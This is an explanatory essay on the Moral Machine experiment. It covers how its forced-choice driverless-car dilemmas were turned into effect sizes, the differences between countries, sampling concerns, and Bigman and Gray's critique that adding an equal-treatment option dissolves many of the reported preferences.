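# The Moral Machine data on driverless-car dilemmas and the heuristics behind the answers

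## What the Moral Machine asked and how answers became numbers

The Moral Machine was a website on which visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes had failed and somebody had to die. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened it in June 2016, and within eighteen months people in 233 countries and territories had given about 40 million answers. Philosophers, psychologists, engineers and lawyers have argued ever since about what those answers are evidence of. Much of the argument depends on how the site posed its question, which answers it allowed, and how the analysts converted clicks into percentages.

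The question comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced a version of the case in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem and devised several of its variants. In the best-known variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Many people who would pull the switch refuse to push him, although the number of deaths is the same.

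Such cases do occur outside philosophy. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* (2018) opens with a truck driver who lost his brakes on a hill in Ithaca, New York, in 2014 and had to choose between hitting a group of construction workers and hitting a café. He chose the café, and a bartender died. A driver in that position has only a moment to decide, but a carmaker could in principle decide years earlier. That possibility brought the trolley problem into the debate about driverless cars.

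### The website and its question

Awad and Dsouza, who built the site, recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* (2018) that they meant it only as a companion to a paper on driverless cars, which three colleagues published in *Science* on the day the site launched, 23 June 2016. They modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to be shared. The site crashed within thirty minutes. Traffic surged again when the site reached the front page of Reddit and when online celebrities filmed themselves playing it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the main analysis, covers answers from about 2.3 million visitors up to 20 December 2017.

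The team changed the site while collecting answers. In October 2016 they added an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, religion and politics, which visitors could fill in after playing. Between November 2016 and March 2017 they added nine languages to the original English: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The site had several modes, including one that let visitors design their own dilemmas and another that presented three classic trolley cases, but the published data come only from the mode called Judge.

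In every Judge mode dilemma, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and two pictures show the two possible outcomes. The car either stays on course, which is certain to kill one group, or swerves, which is certain to kill the other. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by choosing one of the pictures.

Visitors had to choose one of two answers, a format survey researchers call a forced choice. They could not choose "either" or "neither", or reply that the car should ignore the difference between the two groups. A visitor who objected to the question could leave, but the researchers did not collect reasons for leaving, so such objections do not appear in the data.

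In the example that Awad and colleagues print, one answer is compatible with four motives. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Someone who spares the passengers may be favouring the younger group, the people inside the car or the people who broke no rule, or may simply want the car to stay on course.

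### How thirteen dilemmas make a session

Each session presented thirteen dilemmas, in an order that varied between sessions. Visitors could stop partway through or play as many sessions as they liked. One dilemma in each session was entirely random, with any mix of characters on either side. The other twelve covered six dimensions, with two dilemmas for each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status.

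The dilemmas use twenty character types: man, woman, pregnant woman, baby in a stroller, boy, girl, elderly man, elderly woman, large man, large woman, male and female athlete, male and female executive, male and female doctor, homeless person, criminal, dog and cat. Each side of a dilemma has one to five characters.

To build an age dilemma, the program drew a number from one to five and then drew that many pairs of characters, each with a younger and an older character of the same sex. It put the younger characters on one side and the older ones on the other. In the printed example, the man and the boy are paired with the two elderly men, and the woman with the elderly woman. Gender dilemmas followed the same pattern, always pairing a female doctor with a male doctor and a girl with a boy. In number dilemmas, the program put identical groups on both sides and then added one to four characters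 to one of them.

The program also randomised three other attributes in each of the twelve dilemmas: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, illegally or with no signal. These three attributes and the six dimensions are the nine factors in the published analysis.

| Factor | The choice | What stands for it in the pictures |
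|---|---|---|
| Species | humans or pets | any human character against a dog or cat |
| Number | more or fewer characters | one group with and without extra members |
| Age | younger or older | boy and girl; man and woman; elderly man and woman |
| Gender | female or male | the same role in both sexes |
| Fitness | fitter or less fit | athletes; ordinary adults; "large" adults |
| Social status | higher or lower | executives against a homeless person |
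| Law | legal or illegal crossing | a "go ahead" or a "do not cross" signal |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians or passengers | people on the crossing; people in the car |
| Intervention | staying or swerving | the course the car takes |

Some of the labels are imprecise. "Young" means the boy and the girl when they face adults or the elderly, but ordinary adults also count as young when they face the elderly. The baby in the stroller never appears in an age dilemma. In "higher status" dilemmas, the program ranked doctors and pregnant women above ordinary adults and put criminals at the bottom with the homeless. Awad and colleagues left doctors, pregnant women and criminals out of the status estimate so that it would reflect status more cleanly, and they say they do not endorse ranking people in this way.

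The six dimensions allow 1,421,927 different line-ups of characters. Each line-up can appear in eighteen versions, because there are two possible assignments of staying and swerving, three arrangements of passengers and pedestrians, and three states of the crossing signal. That makes roughly 26 million dilemmas, so a visitor would almost never see the same one twice.

Visitors saw a cluster of small drawn figures. A button labelled "see description" opened a text that listed the characters and their fates. The designers hid this text by default "to avoid cognitive load". After the thirteenth dilemma, the site showed a summary of the visitor's choices, with sliders for the nine factors.

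### From clicks to an effect size

There were millions of possible dilemmas, so few recurred often enough to study individually. The team therefore used conjoint analysis, a survey method that randomly varies many attributes at once and estimates how much each one affects people's choices. Market researchers have used it since the 1970s to find out which features sell a product. The Moral Machine analysis follows the version that Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) set out in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, a paper for political scientists.

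In one of their own examples, they showed 311 Americans pairs of invented presidential candidates with eight randomly assigned attributes, including religion, income, age and military service, and asked which candidate each person preferred. Rich candidates were therefore, on average, no older or more religious than poor ones, so any difference in how often people chose rich and poor candidates came from income. The answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case rather than what they do.

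Hainmueller and colleagues favoured a forced choice between candidates because a voter casts one ballot for one of several. They also asked people to rate each candidate from one to seven, so respondents could show that they thought equally well of both. The Moral Machine adopted the forced choice but not the rating.

The quantity that comes out of the analysis is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability that visitors spare a group when one attribute of the group changes, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. For age, with *c* standing for all the other circumstances (who is in the car, who is crossing legally, whether the car must swerve, how many people are at risk):

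AMCE(young) = Σ*c* p(*c*) × [ Pr(spare | young, *c*) − Pr(spare | old, *c*) ]

In steps, one fixes a set of circumstances and takes the probability that visitors spare a young group in it. From that one subtracts the probability that they spare an old group in exactly the same circumstances. One then does this for every other set of circumstances and averages the differences, giving each set its weight p(*c*). No visitor ever sees all these versions. Where chance alone decides who meets which version, though, the average reduces to a subtraction that anyone could do on paper:

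AMCE(young) = (young groups spared ÷ young groups shown) − (old groups spared ÷ old groups shown)

The analysts adjusted for a few ways the design was not fully random. Passengers never have a crossing signal, for example, so the comparison of passengers with pedestrians uses only dilemmas without signals. The site also showed dilemmas without signals more often than the others, so the analysts weighted the answers to correct for this.

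The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that the share of age dilemmas in which visitors spared the young side was 49 percentage points higher than the share in which they spared the old side. Each age dilemma sets a young side against an old side and the visitor spares exactly one, so the two shares add up to 100%. Visitors therefore spared the young side in about 74.5% of age dilemmas and the old side in about 25.5%. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that everybody spared the young every time. The 0.49 does not mean that 49% of people would save the young.

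The published AMCE of 0.49 for age also depends on how groups were paired. In the dilemmas behind that figure, young groups always faced old ones. The team later added a small proportion of dilemmas between groups of the same kind, but Awad and colleagues kept these out of the main results and remark that giving them equal weight would halve the effects for age, gender, fitness, status and species. When both groups are young or both are old, exactly half of them survive, whatever visitors think about age. If such cases made up half of the data, the share of young groups that survive would fall from 74.5% to about 62%, the share of old groups would rise to about 38%, and the AMCE would drop to roughly 0.25, even though no visitor had changed an opinion. The same opinions would also give a figure below 0.49 under the pairing rule in the candidate study, where two opponents could share an attribute.

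### One average, many crowds

The AMCE does not separate how strongly people hold a preference from how many people hold it. For example, an AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young could arise in three ways. Every visitor might lean towards the young to the same degree and spare them in 74.5% of cases. Or 49% of visitors might always spare the young while the other 51% have no view about age and in effect toss a coin, so that the young survive in 49 + 25.5 = 74.5% of dilemmas. Or 74.5% of visitors might always spare the young and 25.5% always spare the old.

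Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, made a related point about political scientists who read AMCEs as the will of the majority. They showed that an AMCE can have the opposite sign to what most people prefer, even when every respondent is perfectly rational. For example, if 40% of Moral Machine visitors always spared the young and the other 60% spared the old in 55% of dilemmas, the young would survive in 67% of dilemmas overall. The AMCE would be 0.34 in favour of the young, although 60% of visitors leaned towards sparing the old.

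An AMCE of 0.49 leaves hardly any room for such a reversal. If more than half of the visitors leaned towards the old, even slightly, the young would survive in fewer than 75% of dilemmas, even if the remaining visitors always spared them. The figure of 74.5% is just under that limit. The age result is therefore fairly safe evidence of which way most people leaned, leaving aside that some visitors answered many more dilemmas than others. It is much weaker evidence of how firmly they leaned, and smaller AMCEs don't reliably show even which way most people leaned.

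Each full session contains two age dilemmas, so the raw answers can be used to test how consistently individuals choose, while a single AMCE per factor cannot. If everyone had a 74.5% chance of sparing the young in each dilemma, about 56% of visitors would spare the young both times. The figure would be about 62% if some visitors always spared the young and the rest tossed a coin, and 74.5% if every visitor always chose the same way. The test would be rough because the two dilemmas also differ in other ways.

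### Why one might suspect rules of thumb

The calculation also requires no assumption about how people arrive at their answers. Hainmueller and colleagues count this as a strength, because their estimate is valid whether respondents weigh every attribute, go down a fixed ranking, or settle for the first option that seems good enough. For the same reason, nobody can work back from an AMCE to the reasoning behind it.

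People may plausibly answer these dilemmas using moral heuristics rather than careful weighing. A moral heuristic is a simple rule that produces quick judgments but can mislead in cases it doesn't suit. For example, "Do not lie" works well nearly all the time, but badly when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, is often attributed to a heuristic of this sort. A parent shows this bias by refusing a vaccine because of a rare side effect while accepting a greater risk from the disease. In the Moral Machine, the omission is letting the car stay on course. The program randomly chose which group would be harmed if it did, so that analysts could estimate a preference for inaction separately from preferences about people.

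Several features of the site made it easy to answer by quick rules. The characters were icons, and users had to click a button to see the text that explained them. Up to ten characters could be on the screen at once. The site was set up like a personality quiz with thirteen rounds, and Awad and colleagues call it a "serious game". They excluded answers that took more than thirty minutes but mention no minimum time.

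In Reddit comments, Awad and Dsouza found visitors turning their approach into rules. One wrote, "This is stupid! The car should never change its track". Others held that the car should minimise harm, or that passengers should bear the risk. People who filmed themselves playing grew visibly uneasy as each new dilemma upset the rule they had made for the previous ones. This doesn't prove that people answered with thoughtless heuristics. Somebody may have good reasons for thinking that a car should never swerve, such as predictability, and a short rule can be the result of long thought. Reddit comments are also a poor sample of two million people.

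However, the rules visitors follow interact with the design of the dilemmas in a way that affects how to read every AMCE. "Save the greater number" settles the two number dilemmas in a session, but not the eight about age, gender, fitness and status, where the two sides are always equal in size. A visitor who holds only that principle must still choose a side. "Never swerve" gives an answer every time. Since chance decides which group stands in the car's path, a visitor who always follows this rule will spare the young in about half of the age dilemmas and the old in the other half. In the age data, that visitor's answers look the same as random choices, even though the visitor may hold a very firm view.

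## The view that the data record what the public expects

Awad and colleagues, who built the Moral Machine, wanted to measure social expectations, meaning what the public wants a driverless car to do when it cannot save everybody. They did not object to visitors who followed a simple rule such as "never swerve" instead of weighing all nine factors, because either way the visitors were telling carmakers and governments how they wanted the cars to behave. On this view, the 40 million answers amount to a very large opinion poll. The poll matters because engineers have to program the cars to do something, and people who dislike the programming can refuse to buy the cars or to tolerate them on the roads.

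Awad and colleagues hold that people should agree on a rule beforehand, however rare such crashes turn out to be. The frequency of these crashes is extremely hard to estimate, because drivers who die can't say whether they faced a dilemma and survivors may never have noticed one.

### Nine preferences in order of strength

Visitors leaned one way or the other on all nine factors. The table lists the preferences from strongest to weakest, based on the average over all visitors. The study's text gives 0.49 for sparing the young and 0.06 for staying on course, and the other averages appear as bars in a chart. The ranges below are approximate readings from a second chart, which plots each preference by country for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The last column converts each AMCE into the share of dilemmas in which visitors chose the favoured side, in the same way that 0.49 became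 74.5%.

| Visitors favoured | AMCE, range across countries | Share choosing the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% |
| Fit over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% |
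| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% |
| Staying over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50–55% |

Worldwide, the AMCE for staying on course was 0.06, which means that visitors let the car go straight on in 53% of dilemmas and made it swerve in 47%. If 6% of visitors never swerved and everybody else ignored the car's course, the average would be exactly 0.06. Few visitors can therefore have strictly followed the "never change its track" rule, unless many others preferred swerving.

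Awad and colleagues describe the three strongest preferences, for humans, for the greater number and for the young, as possible building blocks of machine ethics, or at least as topics that policymakers must consider. They do not say that governments should adopt them. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions by age in 2017. Awad and colleagues think a government that does the same should expect to have to explain itself, and to face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. They are more reserved about the weaker preferences for women, athletes and executives. Critics doubt that these are preferences at all. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) attributes the apparent wish to treat lives unequally to the forced choice.

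The team also ranked the individual characters. It took the entirely random dilemmas in which one side consisted of a single character, and compared how often visitors spared that character with how often they spared a lone adult man or woman. The baby in the stroller came first, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. Doctors, athletes and executives came next, all above the ordinary adult. Large people, the homeless person, the elderly man and the elderly woman ranked below the adult, followed by the dog, the criminal and, last, the cat. Visitors spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult, and a lone cat 16 points less often.

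Visitors ranked criminals below dogs, which is probably the project's most quotable result, but the method makes the distances in the ranking hard to interpret. In a random dilemma the other side could hold up to five characters of any kind, so a lone character often lost because it faced a larger group. Its identity therefore mattered less, which may explain why a cat trails an adult by only 16 points when visitors so strongly preferred humans to pets in the paired dilemmas.

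Awad and colleagues checked whether quirks of the site had produced the results. They recalculated the nine effects for each of the thirteen positions in a session, for pictures on the left and on the right, for phones and desktop computers, and for each visitor's first complete session alone, before the visitor had seen a summary of their own choices. The effects kept their direction every time and changed little in size. But visitors who opened the written description showed stronger preferences than visitors who judged by the pictures. Awad and colleagues infer that the published effects may be too small. Another possible explanation is that people who read a description have firmer views to begin with.

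### Differences between people and between countries

About a fifth of the visitors, 492,921 people, gave the survey answers that the researchers used to compare individuals. The researchers entered all six traits from the survey together, so that a difference between men and women, for example, would not merely reflect the women in the sample being younger. No trait shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. The most notable differences were that men were less inclined than women to spare women, and that more religious people were more inclined to spare humans over pets. The paper gives these differences as 0.06% and 0.09%, which would be negligible, but since the regression works in probabilities, the authors may mean 6 and 9 percentage points.

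Awad and colleagues also split the respondents by one trait at a time, comparing the oldest quarter with the youngest, for example. Both groups in each split leaned the same way on all nine factors. Men preferred to spare women, though less strongly than women did, and older respondents preferred to spare the young. They conclude that individual differences are interesting for theory but not essential for policymakers. This holds for the direction of each group's average. Like any AMCE, that average doesn't show that the people within the group agreed.

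Countries differed more. To compare them, the team described each of the 130 countries by its nine AMCEs and rescaled these so that every factor counted equally. The clustering method begins with 130 clusters of one country each. It merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation inside clusters, and repeats this until only one cluster remains, which produces a family tree of countries. Awad and colleagues found three main branches:

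- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, with Scandinavia and some Commonwealth countries forming smaller branches of their own.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other countries of the Confucian tradition, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, along with France and a number of territories that France once governed.

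The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and much stronger in the Southern cluster, and the preference for sparing people of higher status followed the same pattern. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people. Western respondents were the most inclined to let the car stay on course. All three clusters gave about the same weight to sparing pedestrians over passengers and to sparing people who crossed legally.

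The rescaling makes these contrasts relative. In absolute terms, the clusters differ mostly in how strong their preferences are. Even in the countries with the weakest preference for the young, visitors spared the younger side in about 70% of age dilemmas, against about 80% in the countries with the strongest. The positions of the smallest countries in the tree are also uncertain. A country with 101 respondents who each played one session would have supplied about 200 age dilemmas, giving its AMCE for age a margin of error of roughly ±0.12, when the full range between countries is only about 0.2.

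The team then asked whether known features of a country predict how its residents answered the dilemmas. The table gives the rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings of the countries agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Feature of the country | What it goes with in the Moral Machine | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
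| Individualism | sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | sparing legal crossers | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per head | sparing legal crossers | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | distance from American answers | 0.49 | 72 |

Awad and colleagues offer an explanation for most of these differences between countries. Individualist cultures stress the distinct value of each person, which would make every additional life count, while collectivist cultures stress respect for elders. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it, and may be more forgiving of a pedestrian who crosses against the signal. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule-of-law index goes with an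 increase of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally.

The correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.3 leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in the rankings unexplained, and one of 0.5 leaves three-quarters. The authors themselves raise a second explanation for the link with inequality. Rich people may be over-represented among the visitors, especially in unequal countries, so the preference for executives over the homeless may come from people closer in status to the executives. If regulators in such a country took the answers as guidance, the cars would protect their wealthy owners at the expense of everyone else.

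### Whether the visitors stand for the public

An opinion poll needs a sample that resembles the population, but the Moral Machine's visitors were self-selected. Among those who took the survey, about 70% were men and 28% were women. Most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Analyses that involve age exclude everyone who gave an age above 75, the people who stand to lose most from a preference for sparing the young.

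For the United States, the team could estimate how much this mattered. They sorted the American respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and did the same with 15 million census records. They gave each respondent a weight equal to their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If young male graduates on high incomes made up 8% of the sample and 2% of the population, each would have a weight of a quarter. Twenty cells had no respondents, but these covered less than 4% of Americans.

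Reweighting hardly changed the five strongest preferences, and the direction and order of the nine effects stayed the same except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is fairly good evidence that the main American results do not simply reflect too many young male graduates in the sample. Reweighting cannot correct for whatever led people to the site, however. It assumes that 60-year-old women who played the Moral Machine think like those who did not, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. They also reweighted the data for only one country out of 130.

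The worldwide averages also depend on which countries sent the most visitors, and reweighting by age or gender would not fix this. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France sent more than most. One could give each country the same weight, which would make Luxembourg count as much as India, or weight countries by population, which would let a few large ones dominate. The team calls each of these options justifiable but open to criticism, and kept the raw mix. A figure such as 0.49 for age therefore describes the visitors to one website, not the opinion of any particular public. Other researchers have taken up the separate question of whether countries could be combined by letting them vote.

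Awad and colleagues defend their sample by arguing that the visitors resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to buy driverless cars first. They may be right, and the data would then help a carmaker understand its first customers. The data would be much less useful to a government, since most of the people whom the cars might hit are not early adopters. Awad and colleagues also warn that policymakers should not take the data as "the final word on societal preferences".

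The team put more weight on the agreement between their clusters and earlier research on cultures. They compared the clusters with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries into nine cultural groups according to surveys of people's values. They cut their own tree into nine clusters and labelled each with the cultural group most common in it. About 59% of the countries then had a label that matched their group on the map. When each group could label only one cluster, the figure was 54%. Random clusters, which the team drew a thousand times, matched far less well. But some of the groupings are strange. The United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland share a cluster with Vietnam, Tunisia, Qatar and Bangladesh, while Brazil is grouped with Poland, Russia and Kazakhstan.

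This agreement shows that the country averages carry information. If visitors had clicked at random, or if chance differences in who was recruited had outweighed everything else, the clusters would not resemble a map that other people drew from different questions. The site's languages did not create the pattern either, since almost the same clusters appeared among visitors who never opened the written descriptions.

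The match with the map does not show that the averages are right. If, in every country, the young men who dominate the sample favoured the young by ten points more than their compatriots did, every national average would be ten points too high. The clusters and correlations would stay the same, because they depend only on differences between countries. Nor does the match show that people were thinking about cars. Someone brought up to defer to the elderly would probably do so in any question that asked them to choose between an old person and a young one.

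A companion study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), suggests which parts of such data remain reliable when the sample is skewed. It analysed answers from the Moral Machine's Classic mode, which showed visitors three versions of the trolley problem in pictures with a written description. In *Switch*, the trolley can be diverted from five people to one. In *Footbridge*, a man can be pushed off a bridge to stop it. In *Loop*, which lies between the two, a lever sends the trolley onto a side track that leads back to the five, and it stops only because it hits the one person standing there. The study included only countries where at least 200 people had judged all three.

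On average across countries, 81% of respondents endorsed the sacrifice in *Switch*, 72% in *Loop* and 51% in *Footbridge*, and all 42 countries showed the same order. The gap between *Switch* and *Loop* was similarly small in all the countries with large samples, which points to something common in how people think about such cases. The gap between *Loop* and *Footbridge* differed more between countries as samples grew, so culture seems to matter there. Acceptance of all three sacrifices was higher in societies where people find it easier to replace old friends with new ones, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries. One suggested explanation is that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that might make them look untrustworthy, such as a willingness to sacrifice one person for others.

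The sample for the trolley study was as lopsided as the one for the car dilemmas. Of the roughly 20,000 respondents, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college, and they tended to be left-wing and not religious. But other researchers had found parts of the same order with other samples. Awad and colleagues recount that the Many Labs 2 project compared the three cases in 19 countries and found *Switch* ahead of *Loop* in 17 of them, significantly so in 11. Ahlenius and Tännsjö found the same gap in the United States, China and Russia, using random samples of 1,000 participants rather than people who had sought out a website.

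The figure of 51% for pushing the man is high compared with older research. The authors note that acceptance has been rising for decades and has reached 45 to 60% among people born after 1990, but they add that the make-up of their sample could also explain the figure. So the ranking of the three cases holds up across very different samples, while the percentages may well depend on who answered. It seems sensible to read the car data the same way, with more confidence in the order of the strong preferences than in any particular AMCE. The comparison is only suggestive, since random samples judged the trolley cases and not the nine car factors.

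### Buyers and citizens who can refuse

Awad and colleagues argue for consulting the public on practical grounds. Driverless cars can prevent deaths only if people switch to them and the wider public tolerates them. If ethicists agreed on the best possible rule for dilemmas but citizens disliked it, citizens would keep driving themselves and the ethicists' work would be useless. Anyone who writes the rules therefore has to know what the public finds acceptable, even if public opinion should not decide the matter.

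The main evidence that people might refuse comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, the paper the website was built to accompany. They ran six surveys between June and November 2015 on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each American participant 25 cents. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated the most moral programming on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median rating was 85. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians.

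The third survey, of 259 people, asked participants to imagine themselves in the car, in some versions with a co-worker or a family member beside them. Participants rated sacrificing the passengers as less moral when they pictured a relative in the car, though the average rating stayed above the middle of the scale. They then rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers even if ten or twenty pedestrians died, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice the participant and their relative. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different programs. A car that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

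Bonnefon and colleagues saw this as a social dilemma, in which everyone is better off if all cooperate but each person is tempted not to. Governments often solve such problems by compulsion, as with vaccinations for schoolchildren, so the last two surveys asked about a legal requirement. Participants did not want one. Even when the sacrifice would save ten lives, average support for enforcing it was between 33 and 46 out of 100. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it.

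A rule meant to save lives could therefore lead to more deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars. The paper cites an estimate that driverless cars could prevent up to 90% of accidents. If they prevented the same share of road deaths, and a rule for sacrificing passengers prevented a tenth of the rest, the rule would prevent deaths equal to 1% of today's annual total each year. Delaying the whole changeover by one year would allow deaths equal to 90% of that total, which the rule would need ninety years to offset. The true numbers are unknown, but in any version of this rough calculation the rule could prevent only some of the few deaths that remained after the changeover, while a delay would allow many more.

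These results both support and weaken the claim that the Moral Machine records what the public will accept. They support the premise that programming can put buyers off, but they also show that a person's moral judgment is a poor guide to what that person will buy. The Moral Machine collected moral judgments. Its visitors decided as onlookers, for strangers, and never had to picture themselves or a daughter in the car. Awad and colleagues defend leaving out relatives by noting that the 2015 surveys found no strong effect on moral preferences. That is fair for moral judgments, but the same surveys found a wide gap between the car people admired and the car they would buy.

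The Moral Machine's answers are more relevant to the other kind of refusal, the outcry after a crash, because most people then judge as onlookers, as the respondents did. But nobody in either study had to buy a car or react to a real death, and the purchase ratings date from 2015, when few people had thought much about driverless cars. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects public feeling when the issue was very new and may not last.

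## The view that forced choice creates the preferences it reports

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that the car should treat both groups alike. Bigman and Gray, two psychologists at the University of North Carolina, think this gap explains its most awkward results. They argue that most people want cars to ignore whether somebody is old, male or poor, but that a question allowing only "kill the men" or "kill the women" cannot capture that wish and records a preference for sparing women instead. They tested the idea in three online surveys in 2019 and published the results in *Nature* the following March.

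### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people for the main survey in April 2019 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The American and British samples resembled their countries' populations in gender, ethnicity and, a little less closely, age. Dropping the 647 people who failed at least one of three attention checks left 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. This sample is far smaller than the Moral Machine's but much more representative of each country's public.

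The participants answered eight questions, one for each Moral Machine factor except species. The question on age offered two programs for self-driving cars: kill children and save elderly people, or kill elderly people and save children. A randomly chosen 1,129 participants saw only these two answers. The other 1,223 also saw a third, "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

When respondents had two answers to choose from, the results leaned the same way as the Moral Machine's. When they had three, equal treatment was the most common answer to the questions about age, gender, fitness, status, lawfulness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying against swerving. The only exception was the question about saving more or fewer people. The table gives the figures for gender, from Bigman and Gray's article, and those for age and number, which *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*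 (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) takes from the article's supplementary tables.

| Question | Two answers | Three answers: favour the same side | Three answers: treat equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | at most 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Young or old | 96.1% save the young | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| More or fewer people | 99.6% save more | 60.0% | 39.7% |

### How a shared tie-break becomes a preference

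The two gender figures come from different people, but they were assigned to the groups at random, so each group would have answered the other's version in roughly the same way. If 97.9% of the people who had only two answers would have preferred equal treatment, at most 2.1% wanted cars to favour one sex. Even if all of that 2.1% saved the women, they would account for only 2.1 of the 87.7 points, so at least 85.6 points must come from people who would have asked for equal treatment if the form had let them.

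People who want equal treatment but have to choose need some way to break the tie. If they had tossed coins, about half of them would have saved the women, and the total share choosing to save the women could not have exceeded about 51%. But between 87% and 90% of them must have chosen to save the women. Because most of them broke the tie in the same direction, the survey recorded an overwhelming preference that hardly any of them would have volunteered.

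A hundred teachers might each have to give a prize to one of two equally good essays, without splitting it. If ninety of them choose the one with neater handwriting, the records will show a 90% preference for neat handwriting, even though all the teachers would have split the prize if they could. The percentage reflects how many people share the tie-break, not how much they care about it. A dim memory of "women and children first" would be enough to produce a large majority in the Moral Machine data, provided that most people have it.

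The same subtraction gives smaller results for the other two features. At least 73.4 of the 96.1 points for saving the young come from people who would have chosen equal treatment. For saving more people, the figure is 39.3 of 99.6, so most of that preference remains when people can choose equal treatment.

A car does not have to use sex to decide who dies. Bigman and Gray point out that it can treat people equally by ignoring gender, age and social class, or by failing to detect them, which was also closer to what cars could do at the time. One could argue that a tie-break is still a preference, and that a carmaker might want to know that most people would apparently rather a man died than a woman if somebody had to. But Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment about race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the site had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians, the averages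 might well have shown a racial bias, and this would not have meant that people wanted to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

### A reworded answer and a choice between two cars

The third answer was the only one that did not mention killing, so some participants may have picked it because it sounded as if everybody lived. In July 2019 Bigman and Gray repeated the three-answer version with 843 Americans from Mechanical Turk. This time the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features.

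Large majorities still preferred equal treatment on gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The majority was smaller on age, where 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age and 38.8% wanted it to save the young. Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. This is understandable, because a pedestrian who crosses against the signal has chosen to do so and may have helped cause the crash, while nobody chooses to be old.

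In the remaining survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided only by structural features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car had to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

This was also a forced choice, and it bundled all the personal features together. A participant who wanted cars to protect children, but not to rank people by sex or income, had to accept or reject the whole bundle, and could easily have voted for the structural car. The 89.9% is good evidence that Americans on Mechanical Turk dislike a car that uses all these features at once, but weak evidence about age alone. More than a third of the people who answered the reworded question wanted the young to come first.

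### The reply from the Moral Machine's team

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal (*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, 2020). They agreed that the method of asking can affect the result, but defended their own method. They argued first that visitors could have ignored age. The two outcomes in every dilemma differed in at least two respects, so a visitor who thought that cars should be blind to age could decide by another difference. If millions of people had done this, age would have dropped to the bottom of the nine factors.

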